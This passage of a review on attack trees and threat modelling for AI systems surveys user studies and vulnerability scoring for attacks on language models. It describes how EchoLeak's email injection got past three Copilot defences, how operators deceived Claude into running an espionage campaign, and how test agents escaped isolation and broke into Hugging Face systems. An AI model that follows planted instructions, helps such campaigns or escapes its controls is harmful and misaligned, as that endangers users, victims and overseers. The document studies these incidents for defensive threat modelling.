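The most direct evidence that trees help comes from a 2009 comparison by Opdahl and Sindre, in which participants did the same tasks with attack trees and with misuse cases. A misuse case starts from an ordinary use of the system, such as a customer logging in, and adds what an attacker could do, such as logging in as someone else. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reports that the participants did better with attack trees but had similar opinions of the two methods.

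*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with people working in industry. Schiele and Gadyatskaya report that the effects were similar, and take this as a sign that students can stand in for practitioners. This matters because most participants in this research are students. But the follow-up was not an independent check, because two of its four authors, Opdahl and Sindre, also worked on the original comparison.

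Attack trees may not be the best method available, even though they did better than misuse cases. Lallie and colleagues found attack graphs more effective than fault trees, from which attack trees developed. Diallo and colleagues had two master's students apply attack trees, misuse cases and the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security, to one scenario. Attack trees were easy to learn and gave clear results, but were harder to analyse. With only two students, this is weak evidence.

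Some of the benefit may come simply from having a picture. Labunets and colleagues found in one study that a visual method worked better for identifying threats, while a textual one was slightly better for working out security requirements. In another, they found diagrams and tables equally effective. The law firm might do almost as well with a good table of its attack paths, at least while the tree is small.

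### Reading and drawing trees

Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements*, tested whether people understand attack-defence trees. Their 25 participants watched a training video and then did three kinds of task:

- judge 24 statements about abstract pieces of trees as true or false
- answer yes-or-no questions about realistic trees
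- extend three pieces of trees as instructed

The researchers measured effectiveness as the share of correct answers, and efficiency as that share divided by the time taken. Participants also rated statements such as "ADTs are easy to learn" and their opposites on a five-point scale. They understood the trees well, found them useful and said they would use them. *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2025) added a replication with 49 computer engineering students, which also found good understanding and acceptance.

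People who made fewer mistakes in the first experiment generally found the trees easier, and those who were better at extending them found them more useful. Most other links between performance and opinion were not significant, though an experiment with 25 people could easily have missed a moderate link. Still, Opdahl and Sindre's participants also performed differently with two methods they liked about equally, so favourable questionnaire answers are poor evidence that a method works.

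Everyone in the experiments by Broccia and colleagues had a technical background, so the results may not apply to people without one, such as the partners of a law firm. Schiele and Gadyatskaya therefore compared 53 computer science students with 49 students who had little background in the subject. Both groups answered questions about attack-defence trees and drew one for a scenario of their own choosing. The groups did not differ significantly in how they used the trees or what they thought of them, and they drew trees of similar size, depth and quality.

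This is encouraging for firms that want managers to take part, but the groups may still differ. With groups of 53 and 49 people, a standard statistical test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of just over half a standard deviation, and would often miss a smaller one. Lallie and colleagues had found that computer scientists did significantly better than others with both fault trees and attack graphs. Letting participants choose a familiar scenario may also have helped those with less technical knowledge, and a partner assessing an AI assistant would not have that choice.

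In another experiment, Schiele and Gadyatskaya (*Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability*, 2025) asked 38 bachelor's students to draw three kinds of diagram: an attack-defence tree, an attack graph and a CORAS diagram. CORAS uses different symbols for the source of a risk, the vulnerability, the incident, the asset and the treatment. Each student received news articles about three cyberattacks and drew each attack as a different kind of diagram. The researchers assessed whether each diagram followed the rules, conveyed the attack clearly and showed some analysis. They also recorded the time taken and the number of drafts.

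The three methods did not differ significantly in acceptability, although the lack of a convenient drawing tool may have made attack graphs seem less useful. The students were explaining attacks that had already happened, so the experiment did not test how well people think of attacks that nobody has reported yet, which an analyst drawing a tree for a new system has to do.

### How experts work

In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) interviewed and observed 12 security experts who worked for or with makers of medical devices. Each expert looked for threats and defences in two of three imaginary devices: an insulin pump with a glucose monitor, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. The designs drew on real devices with known vulnerabilities.

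Some of the experts began with a threat, some with a defence and some with harm to the patient, and they changed approach as they went rather than working through a list or following one method from start to finish. They also traced how people would use the device, a strategy that earlier research on threat modelling had largely overlooked. At the law firm, such an expert might first propose limiting the assistant's email to approved addresses, then ask how files could still get out.

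Thompson and colleagues set out to describe how experts work, and say that a study like theirs cannot test which practices are effective, so it does not show that structured methods are useless. But it does suggest a different use for a tree. An expert could explore the system freely, then arrange the findings in a tree to see which routes they missed.

In an experiment cited by Thompson and colleagues, Shull and colleagues assigned practitioners and novices one of three approaches and asked them to assess two systems. People using the same approach produced very different results. If an organisation assigns one analyst to draw a tree, the tree may therefore depend a good deal on who that analyst is, as well as on the system.

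Counting threats is only an indirect measure of security. Fulton and colleagues instead examined the code that 14 student teams wrote when asked to build a secure hub for smart devices. Teams with more thorough designs and threat models wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. The threat modelling may have caused this, or better programmers may also have made more thorough designs and threat models. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to choose at random which teams make a threat model.

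### How much scores differ between attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested traditional vulnerability scores on 56 attacks against language models, eight from each of seven classes. Two classes were jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions. In white-box jailbreaks the attacker can see inside the model, and in black-box jailbreaks the attacker can only query it. The other five were prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, membership inference, and poisoning with backdoors.

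Three language models did the rating: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI. The researchers averaged the three ratings for each factor and reviewed the models' reasoning. They used four schemes:

| Scheme | What it rates | Example of low variation |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, each out of 10 | Damage scores were mostly 7, 8 or 9 |
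| CVSS | How easy a flaw is to use, and its impact | 55 of the 56 attacks work over a network |
| OWASP Risk Rating | 15 factors, including the attacker's skill and motive | Typical skill ratings were 6 or 7 |
| SSVC | How urgently to respond | 53 attacks had a published or reproducible demonstration |

Mansour Bahar and Wazan measured the spread of numerical ratings with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. DREAD's damage ratings varied by less than 10% in five of the seven classes. Reproducibility ratings varied more, by about 18% among white-box jailbreaks.

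CVSS uses categories, so for that scheme they calculated entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of attacks in each category. Entropy is 0 if every attack gets the same rating and 1 if the attacks split evenly between two ratings. Six of the eight poisoning attacks had high complexity and two had low, which gives −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.81.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing schemes do not distinguish well enough between attacks on language models. Their own ratings are less uniform than this suggests. They write that the privileges an attack requires rarely vary outside the two classes of jailbreak, yet the poisoning attacks split evenly between needing low privileges and needing none. The final CVSS scores also differ considerably within most of these classes:

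| Class | Final CVSS scores of its eight attacks |
|---|---|
| Black-box jailbreaks | 3.7 to 8.2 |
| Prompt injection | 5.9 to 9.3 |
| Evasion | 5.9 or 7.5 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 5.3 to 9.3 |

The 3.7 corrects the paper's printed score of 5.4 for a jailbreak with high complexity and a low impact on confidentiality alone. The jailbreak's exploitability is 2.22 and its impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41, so the total is 3.63, which CVSS rounds up to 3.7. The paper also gives two other jailbreaks 7.2 when they should score 5.8.

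Attacks can get different total scores even when each of several factors varies only a little, because each attack has its own combination of values. An analyst could use CVSS to rank the eight prompt injections, apart from two ties. SSVC would help less, since it gives seven of them its most urgent label.

Ratings that vary little can still be correct. If people normally reach language models over the internet, "network" is the right rating for nearly every attack. A scheme could also produce a wide range of scores unrelated to the danger. The better test is whether attacks with higher scores succeed more often or do more harm. Mansour Bahar and Wazan recommend adding success rates to future schemes, but did not compare their own scores with success rates.

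### Whether whole paths differ more

Nagaraja and Bahsi expected CVSS to distinguish between whole attack paths better than between single attacks. This is reasonable, because two systems may be open to the same prompt injection while one makes it much harder to deliver.

Their results for the medical assistant do not support it, because nearly all the branches scored 7.5 before defences. Mansour Bahar and Wazan rated eight prompt injections and gave them six different scores. The coefficient of variation is about 6% for the branch scores and 15% for the prompt injection scores.

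The comparison is rough because the two studies scored different attacks in different ways. But combining steps also removes existing differences. For example, the OR rule keeps only the score of the easiest of the five ways to control the medical assistant's prompt.

The AND rule also loses information because it keeps only the hardest step's score. Path scores might differ more if the analyst multiplied the steps' chances of success, but that would require other data, because CVSS exploitability scores are not probabilities.

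### Whether raters agree

The law firm's opportunist is one skill level short of carrying out path A. If one analyst gave that path's hardest step a skill rating of 3 and another gave it a 2, the first would prune the path and the second would keep it. A difference of one level could therefore determine whether the firm pays for a defence.

The language models that rated the 56 attacks sometimes differed by more than that. GPT-4o rated the exploitability of one jailbreak 6 out of 10, while the other two models rated it 8. Perplexity AI was also inconsistent, rating the effect of some attacks on confidentiality higher under the OWASP scheme than under CVSS. Mansour Bahar and Wazan settled most differences by averaging, which hides the disagreement from anyone using the scores.

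The researchers had to correct some errors. Llama first rated black-box jailbreaks as requiring user interaction, because the attacker interacts with the system. In CVSS, user interaction means interaction by someone other than the attacker, and Llama changed its answer once the researchers explained this. GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores. When the researchers asked for distinct evaluations, it changed three of the ratings, possibly more because of the request than because of differences between the attacks.

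To check the procedure, the researchers had the models rate nine known software flaws that already had official scores. In the printed results, the combined CVSS ratings fully matched the official ones for seven flaws. The SSVC ratings fully matched for only one, although most individual values agreed. The researchers attribute the few differences mainly to changes since the original ratings, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. The official scores had been public for years and may have been in the models' training data, which is not possible for new attacks that nobody had scored.

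Human experts can agree fairly well. The eight in the study by Bitton and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.75 when comparing attack requirements in general. Rating a particular attacker's chance against a particular system is harder, and experts may not agree as well on it.

High agreement can also be misleading when nearly all ratings are the same. Two raters who each label 55 of the 56 attacks "network", and pick the one exception at random, would agree on about 96% of the attacks by chance. A useful study would correct for chance agreement and report agreement on skill, likelihood and impact separately. It would also use raters who work alone, unlike the experts who judged the rankings of Shapira and colleagues.

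### Trees drafted by software

Software could make trees more consistent, or at least quicker to produce. *SynAT* (2026) describes a program that builds attack trees from online discussions about security. Security analysts reviewed 121 of the program's trees for the knowledge base of Huawei, a Chinese technology company, and rejected 19 (15.7%).

Thirteen of those were duplicates of attacks already in the knowledge base. One accurately described an attack through a type of request that web pages send in the background, and the analysts rejected it only because they already had it. The other six were hard to understand. The developers plan to add a check for duplicates and a filter for vague descriptions, which would leave the analysts less to sort out.

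An acceptance rate of 84% is encouraging for a program that collects known attacks, but it is weaker evidence that the trees are complete, because an analyst can accept a clear tree without noticing a missing branch. The trees also come from general discussions, whereas a firm assessing its own AI assistant needs branches that fit the assistant's permissions and data.

In a study that Schiele and Gadyatskaya cite, Katsikeas and colleagues found computer-generated attack graphs more effective than those drawn by domain experts. That result also concerns conventional security, where a program can draw on structured descriptions of networks and flaws. A language model drafting a tree from a written description of an AI assistant would have much less structured information to work from.

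Tests of such drafts should count logical errors as well as missing and invented attacks. If a draft of the law-firm tree replaced the AND under branch A with an OR, every leaf would still make sense, so a reviewer who checked only the wording could miss the error. But the tree would then have five attack paths instead of three, and merely getting a text into the mailbox would count as stealing the files. Tests should also measure the time people spend correcting such errors, which may exceed the time saved by not drawing the tree by hand.

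### Comparing teams on the same AI system

One evaluation does involve a language model, though it doesn't compare teams. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, draws up a general list of assets and threats and applies it to the model Mistral Small 3.1. The completeness score was 0.93 out of 1, because the real system fully contained six of the seven listed assets. This score measures whether the system has the parts on the list, so it cannot reveal a threat that the list leaves out.

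Karagjaur also tried 100 jailbreak prompts. Of those that applied, 78% produced harmful output without the model's official safety measure and 70% with it. The threat is clearly real, but most analysts would have listed jailbreaks anyway, so the test doesn't show that the method helped find it.

None of the experiments described here had teams assess the same AI system with and without an attack tree, or with and without matching attackers to attacks, and then compared their findings with those of a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) offers a starting point for designing such an experiment. The researchers asked computing students to imagine they had built a smart device and to look for attacks on it. Twelve students used a new kind of diagram and 14 used an ordinary data flow diagram,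 in otherwise similar software. The researchers compared the number of attack scenarios each group found and recorded the time spent.

A version for attack trees could give every team the same description of an AI assistant, the same training time and the same deadline, but have only some teams draw a tree. It would need more people, because an experiment with groups of 12 and 14 can reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation. Teams can raise the number of scenarios just by writing longer lists, so the researchers should instead count how many of the testers' successful attack routes each team had predicted, and how many of the team's top-ranked routes failed.

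Testing capability matching would take more care because the testers would have to work within the assigned attacker's budget and skill level, and limiting an expert's skill is much harder than limiting the budget. Suppose a team assesses the law firm's assistant against the criminal group, which has $20,000 and a skill level of 3, and prunes the malicious add-on because it requires a skill level of 4. If specialist testers then got in through the add-on, the team would appear to have missed an attack that it had correctly ruled out for that group.

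## What attacks on deployed systems show

Analysts can use a real attack as a rough test of an attack tree. They can check whether a tree like the published ones includes the path the attacker took, and what threat source and skill level it would have listed for that path.

Such a check, made in hindsight, can give a tree too much or too little credit. A leaf as broad as "the assistant obeys the text" matches almost any prompt injection, so a tree may get credit for an attack that nobody had in mind. A tree may also lack the exact trick an attacker used but still have led the owner to a defence that would have stopped it. The published trees for the medical assistant and OpenClaw date from 2026, so the people who drew them could have learned from the attacks of 2025.

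### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending a single email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, in May, and it became public in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attacker as someone who can email an employee but cannot log in or ask Copilot questions.

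Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the finders' own account. The attack has four steps:

1. An email containing instructions reaches the employee's mailbox.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains the most sensitive information that Copilot can see.
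4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address to the attacker.

The employee does not have to click on anything. Microsoft had three defences along this path, and the researchers found a way round each:

| Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A filter for planted instructions | The email seemed to address the employee and never mentioned an AI |
| Removal of links to outside sites | The software recognised one way of writing a link but not another |
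| A list of sites from which the browser may load images | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch an outside address |

The law-firm tree includes only the email and the assistant following its instructions from this path. Its third leaf is "the files leave by email", but Copilot could not send email on its own, so the firm's email approval would not have stopped EchoLeak. Asking whether each step could happen another way, as Shostack does, might have revealed the missing route. MATRA's tree for OpenClaw includes an image that carries data in its address, but that tree appeared after EchoLeak was public.

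The law-firm tree also has no leaf for step 2, in which the assistant has to pick the attacker's email out of a full mailbox. To make that choice more likely, the researchers used a long email that repeated the instructions under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, so that it would match many different questions.

The threat source is easy to name because MATRA's malicious customer has the same access, the ability to send an email. The skill requirement is less clear, because specialists had to find and combine three weaknesses, but anyone with a copy of the finished email could have sent it. The path might deserve a skill rating of 5 before the discovery and, if Microsoft had left the flaw open, 1 afterwards.

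CVSS reflects the easier task. The flaw's record in the public database GCVE (2025) lists low attack complexity and the maximum exploitability score, 3.9. Microsoft gave the flaw an overall score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, the same as most branches of the medical assistant's trees. They disagree only about the harm, because Microsoft counted some damage to integrity and judged that the attack reached beyond the faulty component.

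The same record includes a score from EPSS, an automated forecast of how likely attackers are to try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026 the score was 7%, higher than for 94% of flaws. But Microsoft had repaired its servers 18 months earlier, so any attempt to exploit this flaw would have failed.

EchoLeak also shows that multiplying the chances of getting past each defence can understate the risk. If each of the three defences failed one time in five, independently, an email would get past all of them only 0.8% of the time. But the researchers worked on each defence until they found a weakness, and could then use the same trick again. For defences like these, the analyst should estimate the chance that a patient attacker will ever find a way round them.

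A small change to a system can hide the last step of an attack from the system's owner. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. The research agent visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might have recorded nothing.

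*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also notes that Microsoft knew of no attack on customers through EchoLeak, and that ShadowLeak was not evidence of a campaign against the public. Both flaws show that the attack path works, but not that criminals were using it.

### OpenClaw and its add-ons

The evidence on OpenClaw is weaker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists prompt injection of OpenClaw deployments among the methods opportunistic criminals use, along with mass scanning for vulnerable devices and searching public code for passwords, but it describes no victims and gives no count. The four cases MITRE investigated came from security researchers.

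MATRA's opportunistic outsider fits Anthropic's description fairly well, but the outsider waits for the agent to visit a page, while the criminals Anthropic describes go looking for victims.

A publisher of add-ons, which MATRA's list of threat sources omits, can also spread the cost of an attack over many victims. An attack tree for one victim does not show this. Path C at the law firm costs $1,000, mostly for writing and publishing the add-on. If 100 firms installed it, the attacker would have spent $10 on each. An analyst who pruned path C because no single firm's files were worth $1,000 would wrongly rule out an attacker who targets many firms at once.

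### An espionage campaign run with Claude

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its AI model Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

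The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to standard security-testing tools. The group's software divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

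A victim's ordinary attack tree would contain this path: find a flaw, exploit it, steal passwords, move to other computers and copy the data. Using AI reduces the time and labour needed at many of the leaves but adds no branch to the tree. Anthropic would need a different tree, with "someone uses our model to break into a network" at the root and "convince the model that the work is legitimate" as one of the leaves. None of the published assessments of pipelines, the medical assistant or OpenClaw starts from that root.

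NIST's list includes state-sponsored attackers, so an analyst could have named the threat source. The tools would not have helped much to identify it, because most were free and widely available. The group supplied the software that coordinated them. The group also needed people who could check the results, since Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

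Outsiders cannot check much of this account because the report names no victims and includes no technical traces of the attacks. Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models.

### Whether attacker ratings go out of date

In its 2025 report, Anthropic predicted that less experienced and less wealthy groups could now attempt attacks on this scale. Ten months later, it reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. The state-sponsored group had to write its own software to coordinate its attack, but free programs such as PentAGI now do much of that work. An attack tree that rated coordination as requiring high skill would have been out of date within a year.

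Anthropic's cases show that some individuals can now run such attacks, but not how many, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop therefore overstated the finding when it said that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals.

The cases also suggest that other parts of an attacker profile change besides skill. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, an attacker used an AI access key stolen from a victim to run further attacks for three weeks, so the attacker's own budget did not indicate how much AI help was available.

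Defences can also become less effective. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. An analyst who had rated an attack as unlikely to succeed against such a product would need to recheck that rating often.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by combining the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

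Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. Using AI inside a victim's network was a better sign of high risk. The 54 accounts that used AI to move from one computer to another had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Far more accounts, 560, used AI to develop malware.

These figures are a reason to recheck skill ratings, but not to drop them. The score measures how concerning a case is, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The sample leaves out attackers whom Anthropic did not catch and those who used no AI. Better detection may also explain part of the rise.

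Tests of AI models provide a different kind of evidence, because they measure what a model can do whether or not attackers use it that way. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges. The model solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. The researchers had also analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks, and they concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale.

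Models have since become much better at hacking. Guru and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, as close to the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. Yet Anthropic found no model of that class in the cyber operations it reported in September 2026. A firm that rated attackers by the best test results would overestimate what most of them can use now. If it relied on past incidents instead, it would underestimate what attackers could do once similar models became widely available.

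Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to connect test results to harm. They model nine kinds of cyberattack, each with four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

An attack tree usually covers only the third factor. If AI help raised each of the four factors by 20%, the chance of success would rise by 20%, but expected harm would roughly double (1.2⁴ = 2.07).

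The researchers estimated each factor without AI, then asked how it would change for an attacker whose AI model reached a given score on two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts did this for one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts made the estimates for the rest. Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine risk models. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, so adding one level to every attacker's skill would be a poor way to account for AI.

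These are estimates rather than observations. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

An analyst can still prepare for change by recording each rating's date and the tools assumed, starting with ratings close to a cut-off, such as the law-firm opportunist's.

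### AI agents that attack without instructions

People chose the targets in the espionage campaign, but in July 2026 AI agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

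The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Before OpenAI's full report came out, Fortune (2026) said the models were looking for answers to a hacking test. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Hugging Face could have drawn an attack tree with the right general path, in which a skilled outsider exploits flaws to get into its systems. It would have had more trouble naming the threat source, because NIST's list separates adversaries from accidents, and the agents had the skills of a capable intruder but no known wish to harm Hugging Face.

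That mixture is the main argument for adding a category. An agent pursuing a task may look for another route when something blocks it, which an accident does not do. The analyst should therefore assume that the agent will find the easiest path, as with a human attacker. But much of the rest of an attacker profile does not fit. The threat of prison does not deter an agent, and it may attack a target that offers no profit. Under the formula for expected profit from Lenin and colleagues, such an attack would have a negative value and be left out.

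It is also reasonable to treat the breach as a failure of the operator's system, since OpenAI chose the tests, reduced the safeguards and built the isolated test environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop, the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

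On this view, NIST's list already has a suitable place for AI agents, since its accidental sources include failures of automated processes. A separate category for them could also draw attention away from the people who can prevent the next breach. Hugging Face could not have changed how OpenAI trained, isolated or monitored its models.

The better choice depends on whose system the tree describes. OpenAI needs a tree with "our agent attacks an outsider" at the root, and leaves for the agent departing from its task, the isolation failing and nobody acting on the warnings. Hugging Face has to plan for a skilled intruder with no criminal motive, and it matters little whether the cause was an accident elsewhere. A separate entry in its list of attackers would make this kind of intruder harder to overlook.

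Either company would have to adjust MATRA's tables, which use capability fit to rate attackers and likelihood to rate accidents. An agent needs both ratings, because the risk depends on how likely it is to depart from its task and how capable it is if it does. A weak agent may do little damage even if it departs often. The rare departures of a strong agent may get through defences that would stop most criminals.

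A single breach is not enough to set those ratings, though this one received more outside scrutiny than the espionage campaign. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models did, and worked with the research organisations METR and Redwood Research on an independent assessment of the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

### What incident records leave out

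To estimate the chance that an attack path works, an analyst needs to know how often attackers tried it and how often they succeeded. Suppose attackers tried prompt injection 1,000 times and stolen logins 20 times, and each method succeeded 10 times. The success rates are 1% and 50%, but a list of successful attacks would contain 10 of each.

The espionage campaign is unusual because Anthropic reported the number of targets as well as the fact that some break-ins succeeded. But it did not say how many paths Claude tried against each target or which of them failed. Even less is known about EchoLeak, where the only known successes were the researchers' own demonstrations.

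Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that victims leave many attacks unreported and discover others only after the system is in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, covered 1,366 incidents by March 2026. Nearly every entry has a title, a date and the organisation that used the system. But contributors often leave out the optional details an analyst would need to match attackers to attacks, including the attacker's intent and how the system failed.

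A firm can fill some of this gap with its own records. The law firm's email filter could log every planted instruction it blocks, which would show how often outsiders try path A. The log would omit emails the filter failed to recognise, and EchoLeak's email was written to avoid being recognised. The firm could estimate how many the filter misses by sending its own test emails, at least for the kinds of instruction it thought to test.
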